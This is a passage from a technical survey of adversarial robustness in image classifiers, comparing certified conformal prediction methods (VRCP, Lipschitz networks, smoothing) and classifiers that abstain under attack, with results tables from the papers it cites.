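Jeary and colleagues tested VRCP in the same PGD experiments as ordinary conformal prediction, at a nominal level of 90%.

| Dataset (labels) | ℓ2 budget | Network accuracy | Ordinary set size | VRCP-I coverage | VRCP-I set size | VRCP-C coverage | VRCP-C set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 0.03 | 76.5% | 1.72 | 98.6% | 4.45 | 99.5% | 5.02 |
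| CIFAR-100 (100) | 0.02 | 55.7% | 6.70 | 97.1% | 22.53 | 98.3% | 23.68 |
| TinyImageNet (200) | 0.02 | 29.7% | 38.20 | 95.8% | 72.49 | 96.5% | 77.76 |

The guarantee roughly doubled the size of the sets on TinyImageNet and more than tripled it on CIFAR-100. PGD had lowered ordinary coverage by only one to two points at these budgets, so most of the added labels compensated for loose bounds rather than for any observed loss of coverage.

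The bounds were tighter for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001 on CIFAR-10, where the sets averaged 2.26 labels with VRCP-I and 2.34 with VRCP-C. Ordinary coverage under PGD was about the same at this budget (87.2%) as at an ℓ2 budget of 0.03 (87.8%), yet the ℓ2 guarantee needed sets about twice as large. On this network, at least, the verifier seems to overestimate the effect of ℓ2 attacks much more than that of ℓ∞ attacks.

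Verification was slower than smoothing on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, taking 0.5 and 7.2 seconds per image, compared with 0.09 seconds for smoothed scores. On TinyImageNet, where Jeary and colleagues switched to a faster but looser verifier, verification took 0.2 seconds and smoothing took 0.24. VRCP-C runs verification only during calibration. At 7.2 seconds each, its 4,500 calibration images take nine hours, after which each new image needs only one ordinary run of the network.

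The networks were small, with two to four convolutional layers. Jeary and colleagues expect that on large networks exact verifiers would be too slow and approximate ones too loose to be useful. They didn't use adversarial training, which they say would give tighter bounds.

VRCP also covers regression, which Jeary and colleagues say no earlier robust method did. With VRCP-I, the prediction interval runs from the lowest possible value of its lower end to the highest possible value of its upper end, plus the usual conformal margin. VRCP-C keeps the two ends the network predicts and widens the margin by calibrating on worst-case scores. In the game where attacks had cut coverage from 90% to 74.5%, VRCP-C raised coverage to 96.6% and the mean interval length from 0.49 to 0.81.

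### Networks with bounded sensitivity

A network f is L-Lipschitz under the ℓ2 norm if, for every input x and perturbation δ,

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖δ‖.

The constant L limits how much the network can magnify any change to its input. The constants of successive layers multiply, so ten layers that can each double a change give a limit of 1,024. For an ordinary network, this product is usually too far above the true constant to be useful, and calculating the exact constant is NP-hard.

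Designers of 1-Lipschitz networks avoid the problem by ensuring that no layer can enlarge a change in its input. They often use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet gave the top label a lead of 10.2 over the runner-up, but the lead vanished within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded network was guaranteed to keep the same top label for any change smaller than about 0.24.

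Massena and colleagues use such networks to build robust prediction sets, a method they call lip-rcp. Their score is

s(x, y) = 1 − sigmoid((f_y(x) − b) / T)

where f_y is the network's raw output, or logit, for label y, and b and T are constants that the defender picks. An attack with budget ε can change the logit by at most Lε. Dividing by T turns this into a change of at most Lε/T, and the slope of the sigmoid is never more than 1/4. The score therefore changes by at most

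M = Lε / (4T).

In the raised-threshold theorem, this M replaces the δ/σ used for smoothing. With L = 1, ε = 0.03 and T = 0.1, M is 0.075, so a threshold of 0.60 rises to 0.675.

Massena and colleagues also give a tighter version. Because the sigmoid increases with the logit, a label's best-case score is the score it would have if its logit were Lε higher. The constants b and T then drop out. If the ordinary calibrated set includes every label with a logit of at least c, the robust set includes every label with a logit of at least c − Lε. If the cut-off is 0.20 and the logits are 0.45 for cat, 0.18 for dog and −0.30 for fox, a budget of 0.03 lowers the cut-off to 0.17 and adds "dog" to the set.

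This correction takes one subtraction for the whole dataset. M is the same for every image, so correcting the calibration scores gives the same sets as correcting the test scores. The method therefore doesn't need separate versions, as VRCP does. After training, the defender can store the constrained layers as ordinary weights, so running the network takes no longer than usual. Training took 10% to 20% longer in a small test, depending on the batch size.

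Sigmoid scores gave smaller robust sets than the usual softmax probabilities, averaging 1.72 labels instead of 2.38 for a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.03 and nominal 90% coverage. The softmax bound must cover an attacker who raises one logit and lowers all the others by the full amount at the same time. In plots for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, Massena and colleagues' sets were also smaller than those of the other methods they tested.

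The method also ran on ImageNet, which VRCP couldn't handle. At a budget of 0.02, the sets averaged 111 of the 1,000 labels, with 97.4% coverage, and each image took 0.012 seconds. That is fast, but sets that large aren't much help, and the budget is very small.

### The cost in accuracy

Limiting a network's sensitivity also limits how well it can separate similar classes. One of Massena and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks had an accuracy of 72.6%, compared with about 90% for the ordinary ResNet in Gendler and colleagues' experiments. On clean images and without any correction for attacks, its sets averaged 2.07 labels, nearly one more than the 1.14 that the same score gave with an ordinary ResNet50. Another of their networks did better, with robust sets that averaged 1.72 labels.

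The gap also appears in certificates for single labels. According to Zargarbashi and colleagues' 2026 work on proxy certificates, smoothing correctly classifies and certifies 56.1% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.14, compared with 35.0% for a one-pass certificate from 2023. The architectures differ, so the method doesn't account for the whole gap.

The accuracy gap for Lipschitz networks may be closing. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report in *LipNeXt* that most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters and often underfitted even CIFAR-100. They trained networks with one to two billion parameters by keeping the weight matrices orthogonal at every training step, and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to eight points over earlier Lipschitz networks at a budget of 1. More accurate networks should also give smaller prediction sets. Transformers remain a problem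 because the sensitivity of their attention layers has no upper limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at budgets comparable to those of convolutional networks.

The guarantee also depends on the code computing L correctly. A common way to estimate the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the guarantee stronger than is justified. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which flawed code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58, although attacks within that budget succeeded on an even larger share of the images.

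### What ordinary sets still cover

A defender who can't accept larger sets may prefer to keep the ordinary ones and find out how much coverage an attack could take away. The floor that Massena and colleagues corrected does this, and they extended it into a pair of bounds:

1. Calibrate on clean examples as usual and fix the threshold q.
2. Take m fresh labelled examples. For each one, calculate the highest and lowest scores that its true label could have within the budget.
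3. The share whose highest possible score is at or below q estimates the lower bound on coverage. The share whose lowest possible score is at or below q estimates the upper bound.
4. Widen both estimates to allow for chance, using exact limits for the binomial distribution.

With high probability, the two bounds hold for every attack and every budget simultaneously. Worst-case coverage can only fall as the budget grows, so it is enough to control it at the budgets where it passes 1/m, 2/m and so on. There are at most m − 1 of these, and coverage changes by at most 1/m between consecutive ones. The proof in the appendix therefore includes an extra 1/m on each side, which the theorem's main statement omits. With m = 5,000, this is only 0.02 percentage points.

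Covering every budget at once requires a larger allowance for chance. Massena and colleagues allowed a failure probability of one in 10,000, which has to be divided among about 10,000 separate limits. If the estimated lower bound is 85%, the allowance is about three percentage points.

The upper bound allows for perturbations that help the classifier, so it doesn't show how much coverage the worst attack leaves. Coverage measured under PGD is a better upper limit on that amount. Apart from sampling error, the true worst case lies between the certified lower bound and the PGD measurement.

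A verifier can also supply the highest and lowest scores. Massena and colleagues compared Lipschitz bounds with bounds from the CROWN verifier on CIFAR-10, using 3,000 calibration and 5,000 evaluation images. The Lipschitz bounds were less pessimistic, but the comparison used a large 1-Lipschitz network for them and a small ordinary network for CROWN, so the result reflects the networks as well as the quality of the bounds. On the larger datasets, the team could calculate bounds only for the 1-Lipschitz networks.

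### Comparing the certified methods

Few experiments compare smoothing with these methods on the same dataset and at the same budget. The table lists those that give exact set sizes, all at nominal 90% coverage under the ℓ2 norm. The smoothing method uses 1,024 noisy copies per image, and "RSCP+" here includes Yan and colleagues' score transformation.

| Dataset | ℓ2 budget | Same network? | Smoothing, mean set size | Without noise, mean set size |
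|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | yes | RSCP+, 8.36 | VRCP-I, 4.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.02 | yes | RSCP+, 26.38 | VRCP-I, 22.53 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.02 | yes | RSCP+, 90.64 | VRCP-I, 72.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | yes | CAS, 2.30 | lip-rcp, 1.89 |
| ImageNet | 0.02 | no | CAS, 1,000 | lip-rcp, 111 |

Smoothing did worse in every comparison, but Jeary and colleagues trained their networks without noise, and smoothing works badly on such networks. The comparison is therefore fair only for a defender who can't retrain the classifier. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the difference is also within the margin of error. RSCP+ returned every label on some random splits and sets of reasonable size on others, so its averages are uncertain by about 10 and 20 labels, respectively.

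In the fourth row, lip-rcp and CAS both used a 1-Lipschitz network with 10.7 million parameters. This is the closest comparison available, and lip-rcp took 10 seconds while CAS took 2,615. CROWN ran out of memory. Massena and colleagues note that they didn't tune the amount of noise for CAS. They also used 1,024 copies, about a tenth of the number CAS's inventors used.

The ImageNet result is weak evidence about smoothing in general. Yan and colleagues' sets averaged 10.34 labels with the same number of copies at a budget of 0.25. The experiments differ, but a guarantee at 0.25 also covers every perturbation of length 0.02. Smoothing has therefore given a stronger guarantee on ImageNet with sets less than a tenth the size.

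These tests don't compare the newest smoothing methods with the newest deterministic ones. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski report that BinCP gives smaller sets than earlier smoothing methods, with far fewer noisy copies. Massena and colleagues describe BinCP but didn't include it in their experiments. Zargarbashi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that smoothing gives smaller sets than deterministic methods, while Massena and colleagues reported the best results for a deterministic one, but the two claims refer to different sets of competing methods. There is no fair comparison under ℓ∞ either, because Jeary and colleagues ran no smoothing method there.

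VRCP-C and lip-rcp clearly need less computation than methods that require hundreds of noisy copies of each new image. They have no such advantage over RCP1, which also runs the network once, though its guarantee holds only on average over the noise. RCP1 also works with large transformers, which VRCP-C and lip-rcp currently cannot handle.

### What every certificate leaves out

All these guarantees hold only within the attack budget, and the budgets are small. In an ordinary image file, each value has 256 possible levels, so the smallest change to one value is 1/255. An ℓ2 budget of 0.03 lets an attacker change at most 58 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image, by one level each. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.001 allows no change to such a file, so the VRCP guarantee at that budget matters only if the attacker can alter the numbers after the file has been decoded.

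Many harmless-looking changes are large by these measures. If neighbouring pixel values typically differ by 0.05, shifting a CIFAR image sideways by one pixel changes it by about 2.8 in ℓ2 norm, more than ninety times the budget of 0.03. Norms on pixel values also have no direct meaning for text or network traffic. Brau and colleagues mention a Lipschitz certificate for text that counts edits instead. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* criticises the certified methods for keeping the representation fixed and only bounding how far an attacker can shift the scores. It instead scores only the features an attacker can't change, which removes the need for a budget but requires a correct list of those features.

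Coverage is an average over inputs, so an attacker who can choose which images to submit, as well as how to perturb them, would pick images from a class whose label the prediction sets often omit. Setting a separate threshold for each class fixes this, and the proof of VRCP-C still holds because clean examples of one class are exchangeable with each other. However, each threshold then has fewer calibration examples, about 22 for each TinyImageNet class in Jeary and colleagues' experiments. No similar remedy can guarantee coverage for every individual input without assumptions about the data.

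The proofs also assume that the calibration data has not been tampered with. An attacker who lowers some calibration scores can lower the threshold, so that the prediction sets for clean test images lose true labels. If the attacker can alter at most k examples, the defender can take the threshold k places further up the sorted list. At most k scores can have moved below the correct threshold, so the new threshold is at least as high as the correct one. This works for altered labels as well as altered images.

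Massena and colleagues calculate a correction that also uses the Lipschitz bound on how far each score can move. They used 4,750 calibration images and let the attacker change 50 of them by up to 0.25 in ℓ2 norm. The corrected sets averaged 2.19 labels, compared with 2.07 without any attack. The increase is small because 50 images are about 1% of the calibration set. Their bound doesn't cover altered labels, so they point to an existing defence by Zargarbashi and colleagues. That 2024 work also shows how to protect against poisoned calibration data and evasion together, though combining the two protections makes the sets larger than either does alone.

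An attacker who can tamper with the calibration data may also be able to tamper with the training data, which would make the score function untrustworthy. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) notes that most earlier certificates protected only the coverage guarantee, and only against tampering with the calibration set. It proposes a defense against attackers who can modify, add or remove examples in both datasets, and certifies individual prediction sets instead of average coverage.

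## Is a classifier that may abstain harder to fool?

Whether abstaining makes a classifier harder to fool depends largely on which abstentions count as failures. Abstaining seems an easier defence than certification, because a classifier that abstains on an attacked image doesn't have to label it correctly.

### When does an attack succeed?

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, counts an input as a failure if at least one of these holds:

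- The classifier rejects or misclassifies the clean input.
- Some perturbation within the budget gets a wrong label that the classifier doesn't reject.

The robust error with rejection is the share of inputs that fail. Because of the first condition, a classifier that rejects everything has an error of 100%, although no attack on it produces a wrong answer. Rejecting a perturbed input does not count as a failure, so an attack that only makes the classifier reject inputs it would otherwise label correctly does not raise the error.

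*Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) reports two numbers instead. The clean error is the share of unperturbed inputs that the classifier rejects or misclassifies. The adversarial error is the share of inputs for which an attacker can get a wrong answer accepted. Tramèr's combined figure is at least the larger of the two and at most their sum, so it can be high even when the adversarial error is low, if the clean error is high.

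### Abstaining near the decision boundary

The simplest rule Laidlaw and Feizi tried is to abstain on any input within a distance γ of the decision boundary. Most attacked images end up just across the boundary, so the classifier abstains on them.

They describe the effect with the signed margin, an input's distance to the boundary, which is negative if the label is wrong. Let G(t) be the share of clean inputs with a signed margin of at most t. The clean error is G(γ). To get a wrong answer accepted, the attacker has to push the input γ past the boundary, so with a budget of ε the adversarial error is at most G(ε − γ).

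Nobody can calculate these distances exactly for a deep network. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore ran PGD on every image the classifier received, and had the classifier abstain if PGD could change the label within a distance of γ. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for an adversarially trained network, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Abstention distance γ | Correct, clean | Abstains, clean | Wrong, clean | Adversarial error |
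|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.1% | 0.0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |

The adversarial error falls from 50.9% to 11.7% down the table, but by Tramèr's measure, the combined error, the most cautious version is no better than the one that never abstains. Both kinds of failure happen to images with small signed margins, so the combined error is at most the larger of G(γ) and G(ε − γ). The larger value is G(8/255) both at γ = 0, where it is about 51%, and at γ = 8/255, where the clean error in the last row puts it at 50.3%.

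The best choice is halfway, at γ = 4/255, where the combined error is G(4/255), or 37.1%. The original network, without abstaining, would have the same error against an attacker with half the budget. These figures assume that PGD finds every boundary within reach. When it misses one, the classifier answers an image it should have rejected.

### Why abstaining can at most double the budget

Tramèr proves that the half budget isn't peculiar to this rule. Take any classifier with a reject option, called a detector here, that has a given robust error with rejection at budget ε. From it one can build an ordinary classifier, which always answers, with no more robust error at budget ε/2. It handles a received image like this:

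1. Run the detector. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search for any input within ε/2 that it accepts, and return the label it gives there.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust at ε on a clean image, and an attacker moves that image by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the result, its label is right, because the image has moved by less than ε. If the detector rejects it, the search will find an accepted image within ε/2, since the clean image is one. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of the clean image, so the detector's label for it is also right. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, in which the ability to detect a number of errors implies the ability to correct half as many.

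The argument works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. However, the search in step 2 is an intractable optimisation problem for a neural network. The construction therefore shows that a robust classifier exists and how to specify it, but it isn't a practical way to build one.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector robust at ε if it rejects every image within ε/2 of an input it labels differently. This is Laidlaw and Feizi's rule at its best setting. The detector's clean accuracy is only as high as the original classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2, which explains why so many clean images are rejected in the table above.

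### What published detectors would imply

The reduction can be used to check claims about detectors. A claim that a detector is robust on 75% of images at some budget implies that a classifier robust on 75% of images at half that budget exists, and one can ask whether anyone has come close to building one.

Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he estimated robust accuracy by subtracting three rates from 100%: the clean error, the share of natural images wrongly flagged, and the share of attacked images missed. This can count the same image twice, so the estimate is, if anything, too low. The table shows five of the CIFAR-10 cases, from papers by Feinman, Miller, Raghuram, Lee and Roth, each with colleagues. The last column gives the accuracy of the best classifier Tramèr knew of in 2021.

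| Detector | Budget | Claimed robust accuracy with rejection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman | ℓ2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Miller | ℓ2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram | ℓ2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Lee | ℓ∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Roth | ℓ∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

Feinman's detector is the kernel density method that Carlini and Wagner had already broken. The claims made for 12 of the detectors implied a classifier better than the best available, though none of their inventors had announced one. Roth's detector was one of the only two exceptions.

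Tramèr doubts that the implied classifier should be better than any practical one just because it is extremely slow. The construction uses the detector as it is and needs no further training data, while the available evidence suggests that data limits robust classifiers more than computation does. For instance, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so the difficulty is in generalizing to new images. Tramèr bases this argument on current experience and doesn't present it as a proof.

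A simpler explanation is that most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks. Raghuram and colleagues did use an adaptive attack, and they reported good detection on MNIST at an ℓ2 budget of 8.9. That budget is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could usually replace the image with a real example of another class, which no detector could be expected to flag.

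Certification rules out this kind of overstatement, and certified results fit the reduction closely. In 2021, the best certified classifier was robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and the best certified detector was robust on 37% at 8/255. With the classifier at 8/255 and the detector at 16/255, the figures were 33% and 32%.

### What the reduction leaves open

Doubling the perturbation budget is a useful gain. The CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison was right on 59% of images under attack at 10/255 and on 44% at 13/255. An ideal abstaining version would therefore be robust on 59% at 20/255, where the classifier alone would be right on fewer than 44%. The reduction rules out a detector that does much better than this unless it also implies a better classifier.

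The reduction also leaves room for faster detectors. The certified detector at 8/255 didn't beat the theoretical construction, but it was practical to run. The reduction concerns the worst attack within a budget, so a detector that catches only common attacks may still be useful against attackers who don't adapt, provided nobody describes it as robust in general.

The theorem doesn't cover some attacks, such as adversarial patches, which replace a small region of an image with anything the attacker likes. Researchers usually measure a patch's size as the number of adjacent pixels it covers. This measure doesn't obey the triangle inequality, which the proof requires, because two small patches in opposite corners add up to a change that no single small patch could make.

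### Learning where to abstain

The boundary rule needs a full PGD run for every image and uses the same distance everywhere. Laidlaw and Feizi hoped to do better by training one network to classify and abstain together, a method they call combined abstention robustness learning, or CARL. The network has an extra output for "abstain", and the training loss is

−log p_y(x) + λ · ℓ(x′)

plus a penalty on the network's sensitivity to its input. Here x is the clean image, y its label and x′ an attacked version. The second term is small if the network gives either the true label or "abstain" a high probability on x′. One version of it is −log(p_y + p_a), where p_a is the probability of abstaining, and the other is the product of −log p_y and −log p_a. Raising λ makes the network more cautious.

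Ordinary attacks work badly against such a network because they tend to drive images into the abstain region. Suppose the logits are 2 for the true label, 4 for a wrong one and 5 for "abstain". An attack that only compares the wrong label with the true one sees a lead of 2 and considers itself finished, yet the network abstains. Laidlaw and Feizi's version of PGD maximises

(highest wrong logit) − (the larger of the true and abstain logits)

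which is −1 in this example, so the attack continues. In another variant, the attack subtracts the sum of the true and abstain logits. Two more begin with the ordinary objective and then turn to this one, gradually or halfway through, because PGD could get stuck if it had to beat both outputs from the start.

They adapted DeepFool in two ways. The first removes "abstain" from the labels it can target. This can fail when the abstain region lies between the true class and the wrong one, because DeepFool may cross its estimate of the boundary between those two classes but still land in the abstain region. The second estimates the wrong label's boundaries with both the true label and "abstain", then looks for the smallest step that crosses both.

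The table compares CARL, trained with the product version of the loss, to the boundary rule at similar levels of caution. It again uses CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255.

| Method | Correct, clean | Abstains, clean | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary rule, γ = 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 29.2% |
| CARL, λ = 1/2 | 64.4% | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Boundary rule, γ = 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 11.7% |
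| CARL, λ = 1 | 52.8% | 46.5% | 12.1% |

CARL's advantage is small on CIFAR-10 and larger on MNIST, where it had less than half the boundary rule's adversarial error at the same clean error. CARL faced a stricter test, because its adversarial error counts an image if any of the six attacks succeeded, whereas the boundary rule faced only 100-step PGD. CARL also needs only one run of the network per image.

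Still, the six attacks were probably not strong enough. Against CARL with λ = 1/2, the best single attack succeeded on 22.3% of images and all six together on 28.2%. Even the best one therefore missed at least a fifth of the images that some attack could break, and a seventh attack might well have broken more. It is also unclear from the figures whether CARL beats the boundary rule on Tramèr's measure, because CARL's combined error could be anywhere between 35.6% and 62.5%, depending on how many of the images it rejects when clean are also ones it gets wrong under attack.

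*ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) also trains for both tasks at once, but it uses a separate rejection function and a fixed penalty for every rejection, including rejections of attacked images. The penalty is below one half, because otherwise a classifier with two labels could do as well by guessing as by rejecting. In a test of telling aeroplanes from the other CIFAR-10 classes, the method reduced the error under attacks of size 8/255 from 32.7% to 16.7%.

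Little of that improvement can come from abstaining. The classifier rejected 3.8% of the attacked images, slightly fewer than the comparison classifier did, and only about half of those rejections were justified. Most of the improvement probably comes from adversarial training, which the comparison classifier didn't have. A classifier can also do well on this task by accident. If the test images had CIFAR-10's usual mix of classes, one that always answered "not an aeroplane" would have an error of 10% under any attack.

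### Must clean performance suffer?

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, prove that a two-class classifier faces a trade-off however it decides when to abstain. If the decision boundary stays fixed, enlarging the region in which the classifier abstains raises the clean error and lowers the adversarial error.

The proof works by counting errors. The added region contains some clean inputs that the classifier used to get right, which now count as clean errors, and some perturbed inputs that it used to get wrong, which no longer count as adversarial errors. Outputs for inputs outside the region don't change.

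For inputs described by a single number, Al Makdah and colleagues also work out how wide the abstain region should be around each boundary. At the best widths, a small increase in clean error from widening the region gives the same reduction in adversarial error at every boundary. If the reduction were larger at one boundary than at another, widening the region at the first and narrowing it at the second would lower adversarial error without raising clean error.

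They conclude that abstaining can improve robustness only by worsening clean performance. This is right for one classifier with fixed boundaries, but it doesn't follow that a more robust abstaining classifier must perform worse on clean inputs than a less robust one. CARL moves the boundaries during training, and on MNIST it lowered the adversarial error without raising the clean error.

The theorem also assumes that the distribution of perturbed inputs is fixed. A real attacker would respond to a larger abstain region by choosing perturbations that land outside it, so the adversarial error might barely fall. The error under the best possible attack couldn't rise, because every perturbation that works against the larger region also works against the smaller one.

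### Refusing images that have barely changed

Tramèr's measure does not penalize a classifier for accepting a clean image and then rejecting it after the slightest change to one pixel. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that such rejections matter in practice. If a self-driving car rejects a speed-limit sign because of a trivial perturbation, a person may have to take over.

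Their stratified measure has a parameter α between 0 and 1. An input counts as a failure if the classifier rejects or misclassifies any perturbation within αε, or accepts a wrong label anywhere within ε. Setting α to 0 gives Tramèr's measure. Setting it to 1 gives the ordinary robust error, where every rejection is a failure, so abstaining has no benefit.

The total robust loss also summarises the whole range in a single number. The user assigns each rejection a loss, which falls from 1 for a clean image to 0 for an image perturbed by the full budget. The total robust loss is the average loss when the attacker chooses, for each image, between an accepted wrong answer (loss 1) and the available rejection with the highest loss. Chen and colleagues show that the failure rates at different values of α are enough to calculate it for any such loss function, so users with different loss functions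 can use the same published curve of these rates.

The choice of measure changes the ranking of methods. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) teaches a network to become less confident as an image moves away from the original, so that a confidence threshold rejects attacks. On MNIST, CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean digits and had a robust accuracy of 75.5% by Tramèr's measure against perturbations of up to 0.4. But for 99.3% of the digits, Chen and colleagues found a perturbation of at most 0.02 that made CCAT reject the image.

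The next table gives failure rates on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The last column gives the total robust loss when rejecting a perturbation of size r counts as a loss of (1 − r/ε)². The first two methods reject images whose top probability is below a threshold.

| Method | α = 0 | α = 0.05 | Total robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with threshold | 50.0% | 50.1% | 0.507 |
| TRADES with threshold | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.503 |
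| CCAT | 72.3% | 100.0% | 0.984 |
| CPR with TRADES | 42.9% | 42.9% | 0.438 |

On CIFAR-10, CCAT fails on every image once rejections of perturbations within 5% of the budget (α = 0.05) count as failures. But 5% of the budget is only 0.4/255, less than half a step between pixel values in an ordinary image file, so rounding would remove these perturbations. This objection doesn't apply to MNIST, where a change of 0.02 is about five steps. With a budget of 0.3, CCAT's failure rate on MNIST rose from 16.8% at α = 0 to 92.6% at α = 0.05.

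### A smaller abstention distance

The last method in the table, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), is Chen and colleagues' own. Like the boundary rule, it runs PGD on the received image and abstains if the label changes, but it searches within a much smaller distance, 0.0055 (about 1.4/255). They chose this distance so that the classifier would reject only about 5% of the clean images it gets right. A distance of half the budget, the best by Tramèr's measure, would have caused far more rejections.

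Their theorem for two classes shows what a smaller distance gives up. If the classifier abstains within δε of the boundary, its failure rate at level α is at most the original classifier's robust error at a budget of

(α + δ)ε or (1 − δ)ε, whichever is larger.

With α = 0 and δ = 1/2, the bound is again half the budget. With δ = 1/4, the bound is three quarters of the budget for every α up to 1/2, so the classifier gains less but can also answer correctly after moderate perturbations. CPR's distance corresponds to a δ of about 0.18. At small α, the theorem therefore guarantees at most the original network's performance against a budget of about 6.6/255 instead of 8/255.

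An attacker can target the PGD check as well as the network. Chen and colleagues looked for images to which the network gives the same wrong label before and after the check, with high probability both times. The check has many steps and no simple gradient, so they ran it in full to evaluate an image and used an approximation to calculate gradients. Of their attacks, this was the best at getting wrong answers accepted. Lowering the network's confidence near the clean image was usually the most effective way to provoke rejections.

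The 42.9% in the table is the failure rate under all of these attacks combined. CPR also did better than the others at twice its training budget, but it still failed on 78.1% of images, compared with 84.9% for TRADES with a threshold. It did worse on MNIST when the penalty for a rejection fell gradually, as in the last column. Plain TRADES can classify many moderately perturbed digits correctly, and CPR rejects some of them.

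### Does an attack make errors easier to spot?

All these measures fix the rule for abstaining in advance. The AUROC instead measures how well a classifier's confidence separates right from wrong answers across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Sournac and colleagues report that, for a standard adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 86.78% on clean images and 97.49% under AutoAttack. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the attack made mistakes easier to catch.

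PGD had no such effect. Sournac and colleagues also report AUGRC, the share of all inputs that the classifier both answers and gets wrong, averaged over every possible answer rate. If e is the error rate before any abstention, then

AUGRC = e²/2 + (1 − AUROC) · e(1 − e).

The first term is the score for a perfect ranking, and the second is the penalty for wrong answers that rank above right ones. For the same kind of network, trained with a slightly different treatment of its images, AUGRC was 12.20% under AutoAttack and 15.54% under 100-step PGD. If accuracy under PGD was at least the 52.07% measured under AutoAttack, the formula gives an AUROC of about 84% or less under PGD, compared with 97.14% under AutoAttack and 85.76% on clean images.

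The AUROC is probably higher under AutoAttack because the attack leaves the images it can't break unchanged, which is also the likely reason for its small prediction sets. The right answers under AutoAttack are therefore all to clean images, and to the easier ones, since the attack couldn't break them. Most of the wrong answers are to perturbed images. PGD also perturbs the images it fails to break, which lowers the confidence of the right answers. In addition, AutoAttack doesn't need to perturb an image further once the label has changed, so its wrong answers may lie close to the boundary, where confidence is low. That would raise the AUROC further, but the published figures don't separate the two effects.

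Neither attack is designed to get wrong answers accepted. An attacker who wanted that would keep raising the wrong label's probability after the label had changed, much as Laidlaw and Feizi's attacks do to escape the abstain region.

### Evidential adversarial training

Sournac and colleagues' own training method, EV-AT, is meant to keep confidence stable under attack. The network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each label. Adding 1 to each amount gives α₁, α₂ and so on (unrelated to the nominal level), and a label's probability is its α divided by their total. With ten labels and no evidence, every probability is 10%. Giving one label 90% while the others have no evidence takes 80 units of evidence, since 81/(81 + 9) = 0.9. The classifier abstains when the entropy of these probabilities is above a threshold.

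During training, PGD searches for the perturbation that changes the logarithms of the α values the most, and the loss penalises this change. If no logarithm changes by more than ρ, no probability can change by more than a factor of e^(2ρ), so when ρ is small, most decisions to answer or abstain would stay the same. This reasoning explains the design but doesn't certify the result, because training doesn't guarantee a small ρ on new images.

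The table gives CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 for networks trained with basic image augmentation. TRADES-AWP is a version of TRADES that also perturbs the network's weights during training.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, AutoAttack | AUGRC, AutoAttack | AUROC, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.11% | 51.63% | 12.32% | 97.49% |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.89% | 55.85% | 11.26% | 93.88% |
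| EV-AT | 88.16% | 55.38% | 10.70% | 96.98% |

EV-AT has the best AUGRC. It beats standard adversarial training because it makes fewer mistakes, even though its ranking is slightly worse. It beats TRADES-AWP because its ranking is better, while its accuracy is almost the same.

Given how AutoAttack treats the images it can't break, the PGD results are probably a better guide to ranking. Under PGD, EV-AT's lead over TRADES-AWP was small when both used entropy to decide when to abstain. Its AUGRC was 13.14% against 13.41% with one kind of augmentation, and 13.16% against 13.28% with another. With the second kind, TRADES-AWP's results varied by almost two points between training runs. On CIFAR-100 with basic augmentation, an earlier method called IKL-AT did better than EV-AT under AutoAttack, with an AUGRC of 24.57% against 26.34%. However, EV-AT takes about a third less time to train than TRADES-AWP.

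### When noisy copies may abstain too

Abstention can also undermine a smoothed classifier's certificate, which depends on the winning label's share of the noisy copies. Suppose the network may reject unclear copies, and the classifier takes the vote among the rest. If the network rejects 900 of 1,000 copies, labels 90 "cat" and labels 10 "dog", then "cat" has 90% of the retained votes but only 9% of all copies.

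Putting 90% into the usual formula, with an attack as long as the noise's standard deviation σ, gives

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.90) − 1) = 61%,

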